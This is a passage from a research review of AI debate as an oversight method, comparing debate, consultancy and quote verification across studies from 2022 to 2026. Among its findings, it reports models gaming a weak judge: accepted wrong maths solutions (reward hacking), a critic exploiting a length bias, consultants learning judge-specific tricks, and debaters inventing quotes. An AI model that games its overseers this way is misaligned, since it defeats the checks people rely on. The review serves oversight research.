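Debater B got the same number with the opposite sign. For example, if the judge gave A's answer 80% and B's answer 20%, A would get the natural logarithm of 80 ÷ 20, or about +1.39, and B would get about −1.39. The reward also included a score from a general preference model, but later experiments worked about as well without it.

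The debaters became more persuasive with training, both to the judge and in the researcher's view. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and found that the trained debaters generally chose better evidence.

In a second version, he also trained the judge to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. For comparison, he trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without any arguments. He tested both on 500 questions that he had kept out of training:

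| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge did not improve, which shows that a judge can't do better on new questions just by learning what correct answers tend to look like. The other judge must have become better at using the arguments.

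However, the improvement came from training the judge. The accuracy figures average over debaters of all skill levels, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Training the judge also required correct answers, which wouldn't be available in the situations debate is meant for. He hoped that a judge trained on questions with known answers could later judge debates on other subjects, but he hadn't tested this.

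The two debaters also needed to be similarly skilled. A large gap in skill seriously affected the judge's accuracy, though less so after the judge was trained.

### Self-play without correct answers

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. They first trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate speeches from debates in studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The model then improved by debating itself.

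The researchers trained GPT-4-Turbo on human judges' decisions and used it as the judge. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were wrong. The trained judge also gave more reliable probabilities, which the researchers needed for the reward.

The software left genuine quotes in ordinary quote tags and put any other attempted quote in "invalid quote" tags. In consultancy, the judge had especially strict instructions to trust only genuine quotes and to "reason from absence", marking a consultant down if a correct answer should have had better support. The sceptical judge in the worked example behaves in roughly this way, so consultancy had a stronger judge here than in earlier experiments.

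Self-play generated the training data as follows:

1. On each of its two turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches.
2. The debate continued separately from each speech, which led to four different endings.
3. The judge gave its confidence in the debater's answer at each ending.
4. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence over the endings that followed from it.
5. The model learned to prefer the higher-scoring speech in each pair.

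For the last step, the researchers adapted a method called direct preference optimization, which normally records only which of two responses is better. Their version also takes account of how much better it is:

target probability of preferring speech 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (score of speech 1 − score of speech 2)))

If one speech left the judge 70% confident on average and the other 50%, the model would learn to prefer the first with about 80% probability. If the averages were 51% and 50%, that probability would be only about 52%, so a tiny difference would hardly affect the model. This training does not require the correct answers.

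The researchers tested the models on 433 HARD questions. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the version that had learned only by imitation. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the imitators (p < 10⁻⁶).

Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time before training and 50% after, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

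Training also changed how the models used evidence. The final debater quoted 96% more words than the initial one. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer words than the initial one, though this difference was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The researchers then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, judge the same speeches. It ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because they had learned tricks that worked on the original judge in particular.

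### Did the replies matter?

Arnesen and colleagues added two new forms of consultancy to find out which parts of a debate help the judge. These are the average results over all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
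| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultancy therefore come from hearing a case for each answer and comparing them. These seven points can't come from refutation, because neither consultant sees the other's arguments. Refutation doesn't seem to explain the other two points either, since the judge was just as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither side can reply, as in two-turn debates. The researchers suggest that these two points come from training against an opponent, which discourages empty claims that would look weak beside a well-supported case.

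Khan and colleagues had similarly found that, with much stronger debaters, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

The replies may have been too poor to be useful. Arnesen and colleagues published a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. Both second speeches open with almost the same sentence, which accuses the opponent of misinterpreting a character's words. The replies in the debate about Eddie and Teena were much more specific. Small models and model judges may make little use of refutation even if skilled people or better models could.

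Debate helped the judge on harder questions as well as easier ones. As a rough measure of difficulty, the researchers asked the initial debate model to choose which answer to defend, and it chose the right one for 66% of the questions. On these questions, the judge was right in 82.5% of debates and 73.5% of single consultancies. On the others, it was right in 65.7% of debates and 56.7% of single consultancies. More skilled debaters made the judge more accurate on both groups.

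### Have newer models repeated the result?

No study with models from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a hidden story, checked quotes and a comparison of debate with consultancy. The closest is a small test by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a broader study of how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. Models debated 20 questions from QuALITY for three rounds before a judge who didn't have the article. The 13 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of ChatGPT-4o available in early 2025. The paper's description of the set-up doesn't mention software for checking quotes.

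Engels and colleagues rated each model as a judge and as a debater, and compared these ratings with its general ability. More capable models were better judges, as Khan and colleagues had also found, but general ability made little difference to the debater ratings. If a debater's rating reflects how often the judge goes wrong, more capable debaters neither helped nor misled the judge much. This supports the hope that persuasive models won't overwhelm a judge, but not the finding that they make the judge more accurate. With only 20 questions, it isn't strong evidence either way.

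Later research has mostly moved to tasks where the judge can see the whole problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This happened much less when a critic argued against each solution. However, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text until the researchers limited the length of its arguments. Limits of up to 150 words worked.

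Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see the problem, and suggest that some of the benefit in hidden-passage debates comes from retrieving evidence rather than from helping the judge check an answer. If so, even successfully repeating the story experiments with the newest models would not show how well debate works when the judge already has all the evidence.

### Is the story still hidden from a model judge?

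A model judge's training data may have included the stories, as Michael and colleagues warned, and the questions and answers in QuALITY are public too. A judge that had memorized them could pick the right answer without using the debate.

The naive baseline checks whether the model judge remembered the stories, and the judge's 48% gives no sign that it did. But with only 47 questions, chance alone could shift that figure by about 14 points in either direction, so the test can't rule out that the model remembered a few stories.

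A model can also score above 50% without having read the stories. Human judges scored 60%, though few of them are likely to have known 1950s science fiction. The blind version of Claude 2 in Radhakrishnan's experiment scored about 67%, which could come from memory, clues in the wording or general knowledge. Some of his questions were about magazine articles, such as the one on whether an American president could have a secret affair, and a model might know something about these topics without having read the article. The 77.7% accuracy of his trained judge should therefore be compared with 67%, not 50%.

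Memory could also affect the result in a way that the naive baseline would miss. A model that does not recognise a story from a short question may remember it after reading a long, exact quote. It might then recall what happens next, including events that neither debater mentioned. Verified quotes would make this more likely because they reproduce the story word for word. Researchers could test for it by giving the judge genuine quotes without arguments and asking it to continue the text or describe later events.

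The consultancy results suggest that GPT-4-Turbo, the model judge, seldom remembered the story. Consultants also quoted the story, yet the judge was right only 54% of the time. A judge that remembered it should have rejected more of the consultants' wrong answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a judge that agreed so readily might have accepted a wrong answer even when it remembered some of the story.

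Memory of the text would inflate the judge's accuracy in every condition, so the 76% for debate could be too high as a measure of what a judge can learn from the arguments. It is less likely to explain why debate beat consultancy, since the same model judged both, and it can't explain why human judges did better with debate.

The problem is greater for anyone repeating the experiment now. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the stories, the dataset and the debate transcripts that researchers have published since 2023, so GPT-4-Turbo's 48% can't be used as a baseline for them. Carro and colleagues avoid relying on a separate baseline by asking each judge for an answer just before the debate, though their debates are about science and technology and have no hidden text. One of their model judges, GPT-5.2, was right about 85% of the time before the debate, so debate could add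 at most about 15 points. If a judge started that high in a hidden-passage experiment, hiding the passage would withhold little of what it needed to answer.

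## Why did later experiments find a benefit when the first did not?

The later experiments used the same dataset as the 2022 ones but had the opposite result. Several parts of the design had changed, so it isn't obvious which change was responsible. The 2022 columns below cover two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the 2023 column covers the human debates of Michael and colleagues, and the 2024 column covers the GPT-4-Turbo debates of Khan and colleagues.

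| | 2022, first | 2022, second | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the passage | Open for 90 seconds | Open for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Hidden except for quotes | Hidden except for quotes |
| Genuine quotes | 1–3 clickable snippets per answer | The same, plus any snippets in the replies | Highlighted quotes | Quotes marked verified or unverified |
| Rounds | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Up to the judge, 2.7 on average | Three |
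| Judge's questions | None | None | Every round | Only in the interactive version |
| Who argues | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Questions | Draft of QuALITY, with a tempting wrong answer | The same source | HARD, all untimed readers right | HARD, all untimed readers right and agreed that the question is clear |
| Debate compared with | The passage and snippets without arguments, or the passage alone | The passage and snippets without arguments | One consultant | One consultant, or no help |
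| Benefit from debate | None over snippets | None | 10 points | 10 points over a consultant, 28 over no help |

Michael and colleagues name three differences that may explain their better result. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent could expose the lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't open the story, whereas the 2022 judges could skim it and may have learned enough that they paid little attention to the arguments. In their summary of earlier work, Carro and colleagues also contrast the short 2022 debates with later ones about a hidden text.

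Michael and colleagues changed all three things at once, so this explanation is only a suspicion. It also leaves out that they changed what they compared debate with.

### Did skimming make the debaters unnecessary?

Judges in the first 2022 experiment could learn a fair amount from the passage alone, which was enough for them to answer correctly between 62.5% and 70.2% of the time, depending on the group of questions. Guessing would have given 50%.

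The workers may also have kept relying on their own reading when they had arguments to read. Those who did well with the passage alone tended to do well with the arguments too (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation between accuracy with snippets alone and accuracy with snippets and arguments was only 0.15. Parrish and colleagues calculated these figures from about a hundred workers, so some of the difference could be chance.

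Although the writers skimmed, their snippets helped judges do better by showing them where to look. The written arguments didn't help.

Judges in the first experiment also had plenty of room to improve. With the passage and snippets, they were right about 73% of the time, while judges in 2023 and 2024 reached 84% and 88% without opening the story. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy across the studies, since the questions and the judges' access to the story differed. Still, the earlier judges had the passage and the later ones did not, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the earlier judges' lower accuracy.

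A shortage of attention is a more plausible explanation. A judge with 90 seconds had to choose between reading the arguments and searching the story. The judges in 2023 had no time limit and nothing to read except the debate. If this is right, hiding the passage helped by making judges read the arguments, though it also took away their best way to check what the arguments claimed.

A pilot for the second 2022 experiment came close to testing this. Parrish and colleagues had 32 judges make their first two judgments with no time limit and no access to the passage. The judges saw either snippets alone or snippets with arguments, so the pilot combined the hidden passage of the later experiments with the comparison from the 2022 experiments. Parrish and colleagues reported that the better half of the judges took a median of 73 seconds for the first judgment and 56 for the second, but did not report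 how accurate the judges were without the passage.

### Did the debates need more rounds?

Parrish and colleagues thought that longer debates might succeed where the first experiment had failed, and so did Christiano. The results with model judges give little support to this idea.

The debaters in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* did not reply to each other, yet even before any training, their debates made the judge about six points more accurate than a judge who saw no arguments. Arnesen and colleagues found that one-turn debates were as useful as two-turn debates.

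Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell sharply after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed about the same. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments so that a debater could criticize the opponent in the second round and answer criticism in the third.

They suggest that the debater on the wrong side becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. But in another of their measurements, the GPT-4-Turbo model used to select arguments rated the wrong side's candidates less convincing in later rounds and the right side's more convincing.

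Extra rounds did help the judge in consultancies. The judge kept asking questions, and consultants with the wrong answer became less persuasive. Longer sessions should therefore reduce debate's advantage over consultancy, at least for model judges, so they can't explain why that advantage appeared.

The evidence about human judges is weaker and suggests that longer debates may help. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after switching to the other answer. These figures don't prove that stopping early caused the mistakes, because the researchers don't say how often judges who stopped early were right.

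In Khan and colleagues' survey of 16 human judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. However, neither group of researchers showed people the same debates cut off at different lengths. In the second 2022 experiment, one reply was not enough to help the judges, but they could still open the passage.

### Did the judges need to ask questions?

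Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment during a debate or only read the finished transcript. But when GPT-4-Turbo put questions to the debaters in debates on 400 questions, every model that judged the transcripts was less accurate than it was with uninterrupted debates.

In the uninterrupted debates, the human judge just read what each side had written and chose an answer, as the judges in 2022 had. Debate still beat consultancy, so the judge's questions can't be necessary for the later result.

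The judge's questions may have mattered more in 2023, because those debates had no fixed length. Someone had to decide what was still unclear and when to stop, and the debaters had done this badly in the pilot. Khan and colleagues' debates always ended after three rounds, which left room for only two comments from the judge. We can therefore learn little from their test about a judge who can keep asking until a point is settled.

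### Better debaters, or clearer questions?

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, so the debaters' skill matters. But the 2022 writers weren't obviously unskilled, since the research team had rated their arguments highly.

Skill also isn't the whole explanation. Debate had no advantage when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, but it did in Khan and colleagues' first test, which used a GPT-4 model with the same name and no selection among candidate arguments. The instructions may account for the difference, since Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have refined theirs enough to bring out the model's full ability.

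The 2022 writers may have had less reason to be careful, because they never had to defend their arguments after handing them in. A student in 2023 who misdescribed a scene might have to explain it to the judge in the next round. This could have made the arguments more honest without making the debaters more skilled, but no experiment has separated the effects of honesty and skill.

The choice of questions may also explain the difference. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate works badly on questions of interpretation, where both answers are partly defensible. The later experiments used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which should exclude many questions of that kind. The 2022 experiment also excluded questions marked as ambiguous, but its filter was looser.

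The two sets of questions probably overlap, however. In 2022, a wrong answer could qualify if at least three of the five timed annotators chose it. Any question with such an answer also meets the main condition for the HARD subset, that most timed annotators got it wrong. The arguments didn't help on these questions either.

The difficulty of skimming for the answer therefore doesn't explain the change. The stricter requirement that untimed readers agree might still explain it, because nobody has used the 2022 questions in the later design.

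### Genuine quotes in both periods

Genuine quotes cannot explain the difference in results either, because the judges in 2022 also had them and could even look them up in the story.

Judges in the first experiment probably didn't see much less quoted text either. Writers chose an average of 2.4 snippets per argument, each up to 250 characters, which allows up to about 600 characters for each answer and 1,200 for both. The human debaters of 2023 together quoted roughly 980 characters per debate.

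Genuine quotes may still be important. Debate may need them to work, in which case they would be present in every success and in some failures. They may also matter more when the judge can't read the passage. A judge in 2022 who doubted an argument could look at the story, but a later judge had to take everything in the debate on trust except the verified quotes. Measuring how much they matter requires an experiment that removes the quotes or the verification marks and keeps everything else the same.

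### The comparison changed too

In 2022, the main question was whether written arguments help a judge who already has the best extracts for both answers. The later experiments asked whether a debate, with its quotes and arguments together, helps more than a single consultant or no help at all. A debate can fail the first test and pass the second, because its total benefit has two parts:

benefit of debate over no help = benefit of the quotes + further benefit of the arguments

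The negative results of 2022 concern only the effect of adding arguments to the quotes. Suppose a judge who can't see the passage guesses and is right 50% of the time. Quotes for both answers raise the judge's accuracy to 80%, and adding arguments doesn't change it. A researcher who compares the debate with the quotes alone will correctly report no benefit, while one who compares it with no help will correctly report a gain of 30 percentage points.

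The figures from the first 2022 experiment show the same thing on a smaller scale:

| How the wrong answer qualified | Gain from snippets | Further change from arguments | Total gain over the passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | +5.3 | −1.6 | +3.7 |
| Timed annotators only | +3.8 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Untimed annotators only | +9.8 | −4.6 | +5.2 |

If Parrish and colleagues had left out the condition with snippets but no arguments, their results would have looked like a small success for debate.

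*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) expresses the general point as a condition. Debate can help a judge only if

I(Y; M | X₀) > 0

Here Y is the right answer, M is what the debaters say, and X₀ is what the judge already has. The left side measures how much M reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X₀. In the 2022 comparison, the snippets are part of X₀, so only the arguments can contribute. When debate is compared with no help, the quotes are part of M, so they count toward debate's measured benefit.

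The condition describes an ideal judge who has taken in everything in X₀. In the 2022 experiments, such a judge would know the whole story and gain nothing even from the snippets. The real judges had 90 seconds and did gain from them, because the snippets saved them some searching.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy could also come from showing the judge evidence for both answers, even if the arguments add nothing to that evidence. A consultant may quote as much as two debaters together, but chooses every quote to support one answer. In the 2022 experiment, even judges who saw only the snippets had evidence for both answers.

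Arnesen and colleagues' results support this. When the judge read two consultants' cases together, one for each answer, accuracy came within two points of debate. But in Elasky and colleagues' preliminary test on programming problems, which the judge could see in full, adding a second consultant made no detectable difference with the larger of two judge models and made the smaller one significantly worse. The second consultant may have helped only on the stories because there it provided quotes the judge could not otherwise see.

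### The missing experiment

Sorting the results by comparison and by access to the passage shows which combinations researchers have tried with human judges:

| Debate compared with | Judge can open the passage | Passage hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The same quotes without arguments | No benefit | No published accuracy |
| One consultant | Not tested | 10 points |
| No quotes or arguments | 1 to 5 points | 28 points |

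Between 2022 and 2023, researchers hid the passage and changed the comparison at the same time, so we can't tell from the human results how much each change contributed. Michael and colleagues named three differences, but only the effect of the judge's questions has been tested directly with people. Tests of the number of rounds have used model judges, and no published study has compared the same debates with and without the judge being able to read the passage.

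The most useful missing experiment would hide the passage from human judges and show some a full debate and others only its quotes. When Khan and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it did better with the quotes alone. This suggests that much of the change in results since 2022 comes from changing what debate is compared against. People might benefit more from the arguments than GPT-4-Turbo did, since they judged the same kind of debate more accurately.

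## How much of the gain comes from verified quotes?

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Khan and colleagues took parts of the debate away. They ran debates and consultancies in three versions:

- **Quotes only:** the experts could show the judge extracts from the story but could not comment on them.
- **Arguments only:** the experts could write arguments but had no quote tool.
- **Both:** the experts had arguments and quotes, as in the main experiment.

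GPT-4-Turbo played both the experts and the judge, with best-of-16 selection for the experts. In both debates and consultancies, the judge was most accurate with quotes only and least accurate with arguments only. The appendix shows the differences in a chart without printed percentages, and describes accuracy with quotes alone as "much higher" than with quotes and arguments together.

The quote tool helped a judge who was reading arguments. Khan and colleagues say this is because experts with the wrong answer can lie more easily when they don't have to quote. Adding arguments to the quotes hurt the judge, which they explain by saying that any free text makes those experts more persuasive. They still kept the arguments in their main experiment, because people find a debate with commentary more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

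Quotes may account for this judge's whole gain from debate. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time with no help (the naive baseline) and 76% of the time after a full debate. If full debates did about as well in the smaller test, then the judge scored above 76% with quotes alone, and adding the arguments lowered its accuracy. The appendix doesn't compare arguments alone with the naive baseline, so it is unclear whether a debate without quotes is any better than no debate.

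### Why would arguments make the judge worse?

A debater with the wrong answer usually needs commentary more than its opponent does. In the debate about Eddie and Teena, the line about eating their sandwiches and going home supports the correct answer with little explanation. The lecture on isotopes supports the wrong answer only if a debater tells the judge that it took place on the hike. Without commentary, debater B could still have quoted the lecture but could not have called the hike an educational journey.

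Debater A would have lost something too, since A used commentary to point out that the lecture came later, at dinner. Arguments can therefore help either side, and the test shows only that they helped the wrong side more when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how the framing of truthful evidence can shape an overseer's interpretation of it. An exchange may verify the right claim and still leave the overseer with an interpretation that one side chose strategically. Quote tools are more exposed to this problem than the debates discussed in the paper, because they verify only the words, not any claim about them.

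The 2022 experiments, which used human judges, suggest the same. The judges were slightly less accurate when they saw both arguments and snippets than when they saw snippets alone. But Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had little or no effect, whereas Khan and colleagues describe a large effect.

One possible reason is that the judges in 2022 could open the passage, so misleading comments had less effect. GPT-4-Turbo may also be easier to persuade of a wrong answer than a person is. The large advantage of quotes alone could also be partly an artifact. If the word limit stayed the same, experts who wrote no commentary had room to quote more of the story, and long exact quotes might help a model recall a story from its training data. A test with human judges and equal amounts of quoted text would address most of these doubts, but nobody has published one.

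### Do human judges rely on the quotes?

Khan and colleagues surveyed their 21 human judges. Of the 16 who replied, 13 (81%) said that they mostly relied on quotes when making a decision. With so few answers, the true share among judges like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 96%.

The judges also filled in the survey before the main experiment, after the fourth round of pilot tests. When that round began in late November 2023, the researchers had not yet limited the length of arguments or settled on best-of-16 selection, so the judges were describing somewhat different debates from those behind the 88% figure.

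Earlier judges gave similar answers. Parrish and colleagues surveyed judges after the pilot for the second 2022 experiment, and many of the 28 who responded said they relied on the snippets, more to rule an answer out than to rule one in. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy, who demanded to see only yellow text, evidently relied on quotes too.

These answers don't measure how much the quotes improved accuracy. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, and a judge can rely on quotes and still be misled by them. The judges in Khan and colleagues' survey also seem to have valued the commentary, since 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% said length made no difference.

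The survey asked about quotes but not about verification. A judge might rely on a quote because the page shows it in green, or because it is the most specific part of the argument. The judges had to explain every decision in writing, so researchers could check the survey against how often judges cite a quote in their explanations and how often they mention that it is verified. Researchers could also test whether such decisions are more accurate.

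### The first expert and the opponent

The main results of Khan and colleagues allow a different division of the gain, between what one expert adds and what an opponent adds:

| Judge | No help | One expert | Two opposing experts | Added by the first expert | Added by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 18 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 6 points | 22 points |

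Human judges and the model judge both gained 28 points in total, but the opponent accounts for about a third of the gain for the humans and nearly four fifths for the model.

Adding an opponent helped the model more than it helped people because the model tended to believe whatever a single consultant told it, not because it made better use of debates. People were more accurate than the model by 24 points after a consultancy and by 12 points after a debate.

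For people, the first expert's contribution is less certain than the opponent's, because the 60% baseline comes from a different set of questions. If people had scored 50% on the main questions without help, the first expert would have added 28 points instead of 18, and the opponent's share of the total gain would have been 26% instead of 36%.

Carro and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each judge for an answer before the debate. They also found that judges who started with less confidence benefited more, so a gain measured on one group of judges may not carry over to another.

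The total gain also varies between experiments. It was only 6 to 11 points in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, where the judge had a higher baseline without arguments.

### Why this split doesn't measure verification

Comparing consultancy with debate does not separate the effect of quotes from the effect of debate, because consultants had the quote tool too. The 18 points that human judges gained from one expert include the effects of genuine quotes, the consultant's arguments, and the questions put to the consultant.

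The opponent's 10 points may also depend on the quote tool. In the debate about Pashkov, one side quoted the scene in which he plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The other side could not claim that the scene was made up, because the judge could see that the words came from the story. Without that verification, the first side could still have described the scene, but the judge would have had less reason to believe it.

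Judges' mistakes in consultancies suggest that this kind of counter-evidence matters. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants often chose genuine quotes that made their answer look plausible and avoided those that would have disproved it.

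In a debate, an opponent can supply quotes that the other debater leaves out. This may be why judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though consultancies revealed more of the story.

The contributions of the opponent and of verification can't be added together. In the earlier worked example, a trusting judge scores 90% with both, but 50% if either is missing. Each accounts for the entire 40-point gain, because neither helps this judge without the other.

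Now suppose the judge is somewhat sceptical and scores 70% after a consultancy with verified quotes. A table like the one above would attribute 20 points to the first expert and 20 to the opponent. Removing verification would still lower the judge's score in a debate by 40 points. The table would look almost the same as a real result, and it would not show that the whole gain depended on the quote tool.

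### What disappears when the quotes do

The arguments-only test comes closer to measuring the effect of verification, but it takes away both the story's words and the mark that shows the judge they are genuine.

Losing the text's exact words would matter even if every expert were honest, because a summary of Eddie's conversation at dinner leaves out details the judge could have used, such as who asked him the question. Losing the verification mark matters when an expert may be lying, because the judge can no longer tell an accurate account from an invented one. The fall in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found combines these two losses.

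The version with quotes only doesn't separate them either. It takes away the commentary but keeps the marks.

Suppose a debater quotes Eddie's line about the sandwiches, and the judge sees it in ordinary quotation marks with no sign of whether the software found it in the story. If the judge were as accurate as with verified quotes, the gain would come from the quoted words themselves, and verification would add little. If accuracy fell to the level of arguments alone, the quoted words would be useful only because they were verified.

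### Changing the marks but keeping the words

Khan and colleagues ran one experiment of roughly this kind while improving the instructions for their model judges. In transcripts of debates on 150 questions, they either removed the quote tags from one debater's arguments or changed that debater's tags from "verified" to "unverified". They did this separately for the debater with the correct answer and the debater with the wrong one, then gave the edited transcripts to the judge.

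With an early set of instructions, the judge believed unverified quotes as much as verified ones, and accuracy stayed about the same however the researchers changed the tags. The researchers then explained the quote system more firmly and told the judge to think about it before answering. With these new instructions, accuracy was high when the researchers marked the wrong side's quotes as unverified and low when they marked the right side's quotes as unverified.

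Since the words were the same each time, this shows that the marks alone can change a model judge's decisions, though they don't always. Khan and colleagues list the tendency to believe unverified quotes as one of four biases in their model judges, and say that it sometimes appeared even when the judge was told not to trust such quotes.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the marks added in ordinary debates. A false mark on one side gives the judge a strong reason to prefer the other side, but hiding the marks on both sides would not. The instructions also told the judge to distrust quotes without tags, so removing one debater's tags penalized that debater as well as removing information. These results are also for a model judge, GPT-4-Turbo. People might pay more attention to a green or yellow highlight than the model did to a tag, or they might soon stop noticing the colors.

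The early instructions also raise the possibility that a judge who ignores the marks will seldom be misled by a false quote if most quotes are genuine. Most quotes from GPT-4-Turbo debaters passed the check, so the judge may learn little from the marks in debates like these, even if the check is why the debaters quote so accurately.

### Have later studies varied the marks?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have hidden or falsified the verification marks while leaving the quotes in place. Later experiments have mostly kept the quote-verification system unchanged or used tasks that don't need it.

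Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared many kinds of task and several forms of debate, but every debate about an article the judge could not read included marks on verified quotes.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debaters argue about factual claims and can draw on reference sources. They may highlight evidence with a special tag and add the source's web address. The model judge is told to weigh how credible the sources are and how well the debaters use them, but its instructions don't mention a tag for evidence that has failed a check. A genuine quote from a story is good evidence about the story, but a genuine quote from a website may still be false, so the judge has to assess more than whether the quote is genuine.

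Elasky and colleagues suggest that debates about stories may help partly by retrieving evidence. This fits the result with quotes alone, but their own experiments have no hidden text to quote. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an overview of safety research, notes that debate doesn't significantly beat asking a weak model judge directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters. This also fits, but those tasks have neither hidden text nor quotes from it, so they can't show how much verification alone contributes.

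### The experiment that would separate them

The missing experiment needs four conditions. The judge hears from one consultant or two debaters, and the software either shows whether each quote is genuine or hides it. Khan and colleagues have already measured half of this design:

| | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Marks shown | People 78%, GPT-4-Turbo 54% | People 88%, GPT-4-Turbo 76% |
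| Marks hidden | Not measured | Not measured |

With all four results, a researcher could calculate:

effect of the marks in a debate = debate with marks − debate without marks

effect of the marks in a consultancy = consultancy with marks − consultancy without marks

If the first effect is larger than the second, the marks and the opponent each make the other more useful. If the second is larger, an opponent partly replaces the marks, perhaps by exposing invented quotes.

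Here are three invented outcomes for human judges, each of them compatible with the known 78% and 88%:

| Invented outcome | Consultancy, marks hidden | Debate, marks hidden | Marks add to consultancy | Marks add to debate | Opponent adds without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks matter little | 76% | 86% | 2 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| The opponent needs the marks | 65% | 65% | 13 points | 23 points | 0 points |
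| The opponent replaces the marks | 60% | 85% | 18 points | 3 points | 25 points |

Existing results with people don't rule out any of these. In the first case, researchers could extend debate to subjects where nobody can verify quotes. In the second, debate would be useless there.

Researchers could hide the marks in two ways, which would answer different questions. The simpler way is to run the debates as usual and remove the marks before the judge reads the transcripts. Judges with and without the marks would then read the same words, so any difference in accuracy would come from seeing the marks. But the debaters would still have written their arguments expecting their quotes to be checked, so most quotes would probably be genuine.

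The other way is to switch off the check and tell the debaters. They could then invent quotes, so the experiment would also measure how much the check discourages lying. The scoring model that picks the best of 16 arguments should not see the marks either, or it would keep rejecting arguments with failed quotes. In both versions, the judge would need new instructions saying that a quote may or may not be genuine, because the existing ones would lead the judge to distrust every quote.

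The gap between the two versions would depend on how often debaters lie. In the worked example, suppose that the debater with the wrong answer invents a convincing quote in a share *f* of debates, and that the other debater never does. A judge who can't tell the quotes apart, but believes a debater who is the only one to offer a quote, is then right with probability:

0.9 − 0.5 × *f*

The judge would be right 90% of the time if the debater never invented a quote, 85% if it did so in a tenth of debates, and 65% if it did so in half of them. Verification would therefore be worth 0, 5 or 25 points in the same experiment, depending on the debater. (The formula holds until *f* reaches 0.8, when a lone quote stops being a sign of the right answer.)

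Khan and colleagues used models that their developers had trained to be honest, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Removing the marks that show which quotes are verified might barely lower the judge's accuracy in debates between these models, but that result would not show what happens with a debater that invents quotes whenever it can. The experiment would be more informative with debaters that researchers had trained to win when quotes were not verified.

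A human version would need about 220 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 78%, and about 770 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 83%. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements across four conditions, or roughly 240 in each, and these weren't fully independent because several people judged each question. An experiment of that size could detect a large effect of the marks but would probably miss a small one.

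Model judges would be much cheaper. A researcher could take existing debates and consultancies, remove the marks from both sides, and have a model judge them again with new instructions. This would fill in the bottom row of the table for a model judge in the simpler version.

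## Why do judges still err when the quotes are genuine?

Human judges who could rely on genuine quotes still chose the wrong answer in 16% of Michael and colleagues' debates between people and 12% of Khan and colleagues' debates between models. Both groups reviewed every mistake and labelled its causes. Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each of the 161 wrong judgements in their main experiment.

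One mistake can have several labels. For example, if a judge stops after a single round, before the debater with the right answer has quoted the best line, the judge and the debater are both partly at fault and the mistake counts twice. The percentages for mistaken debates therefore add up to about 242% in the first study and 183% in the second, an average of 2.4 and 1.8 labels per mistaken debate.

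These are the causes that both groups used. The 2023 columns cover the sessions between people, and the 2024 columns cover the sessions with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert.

| Cause | Consultancies, 2023 | Debates, 2023 | Consultancies, 2024 | Debates, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
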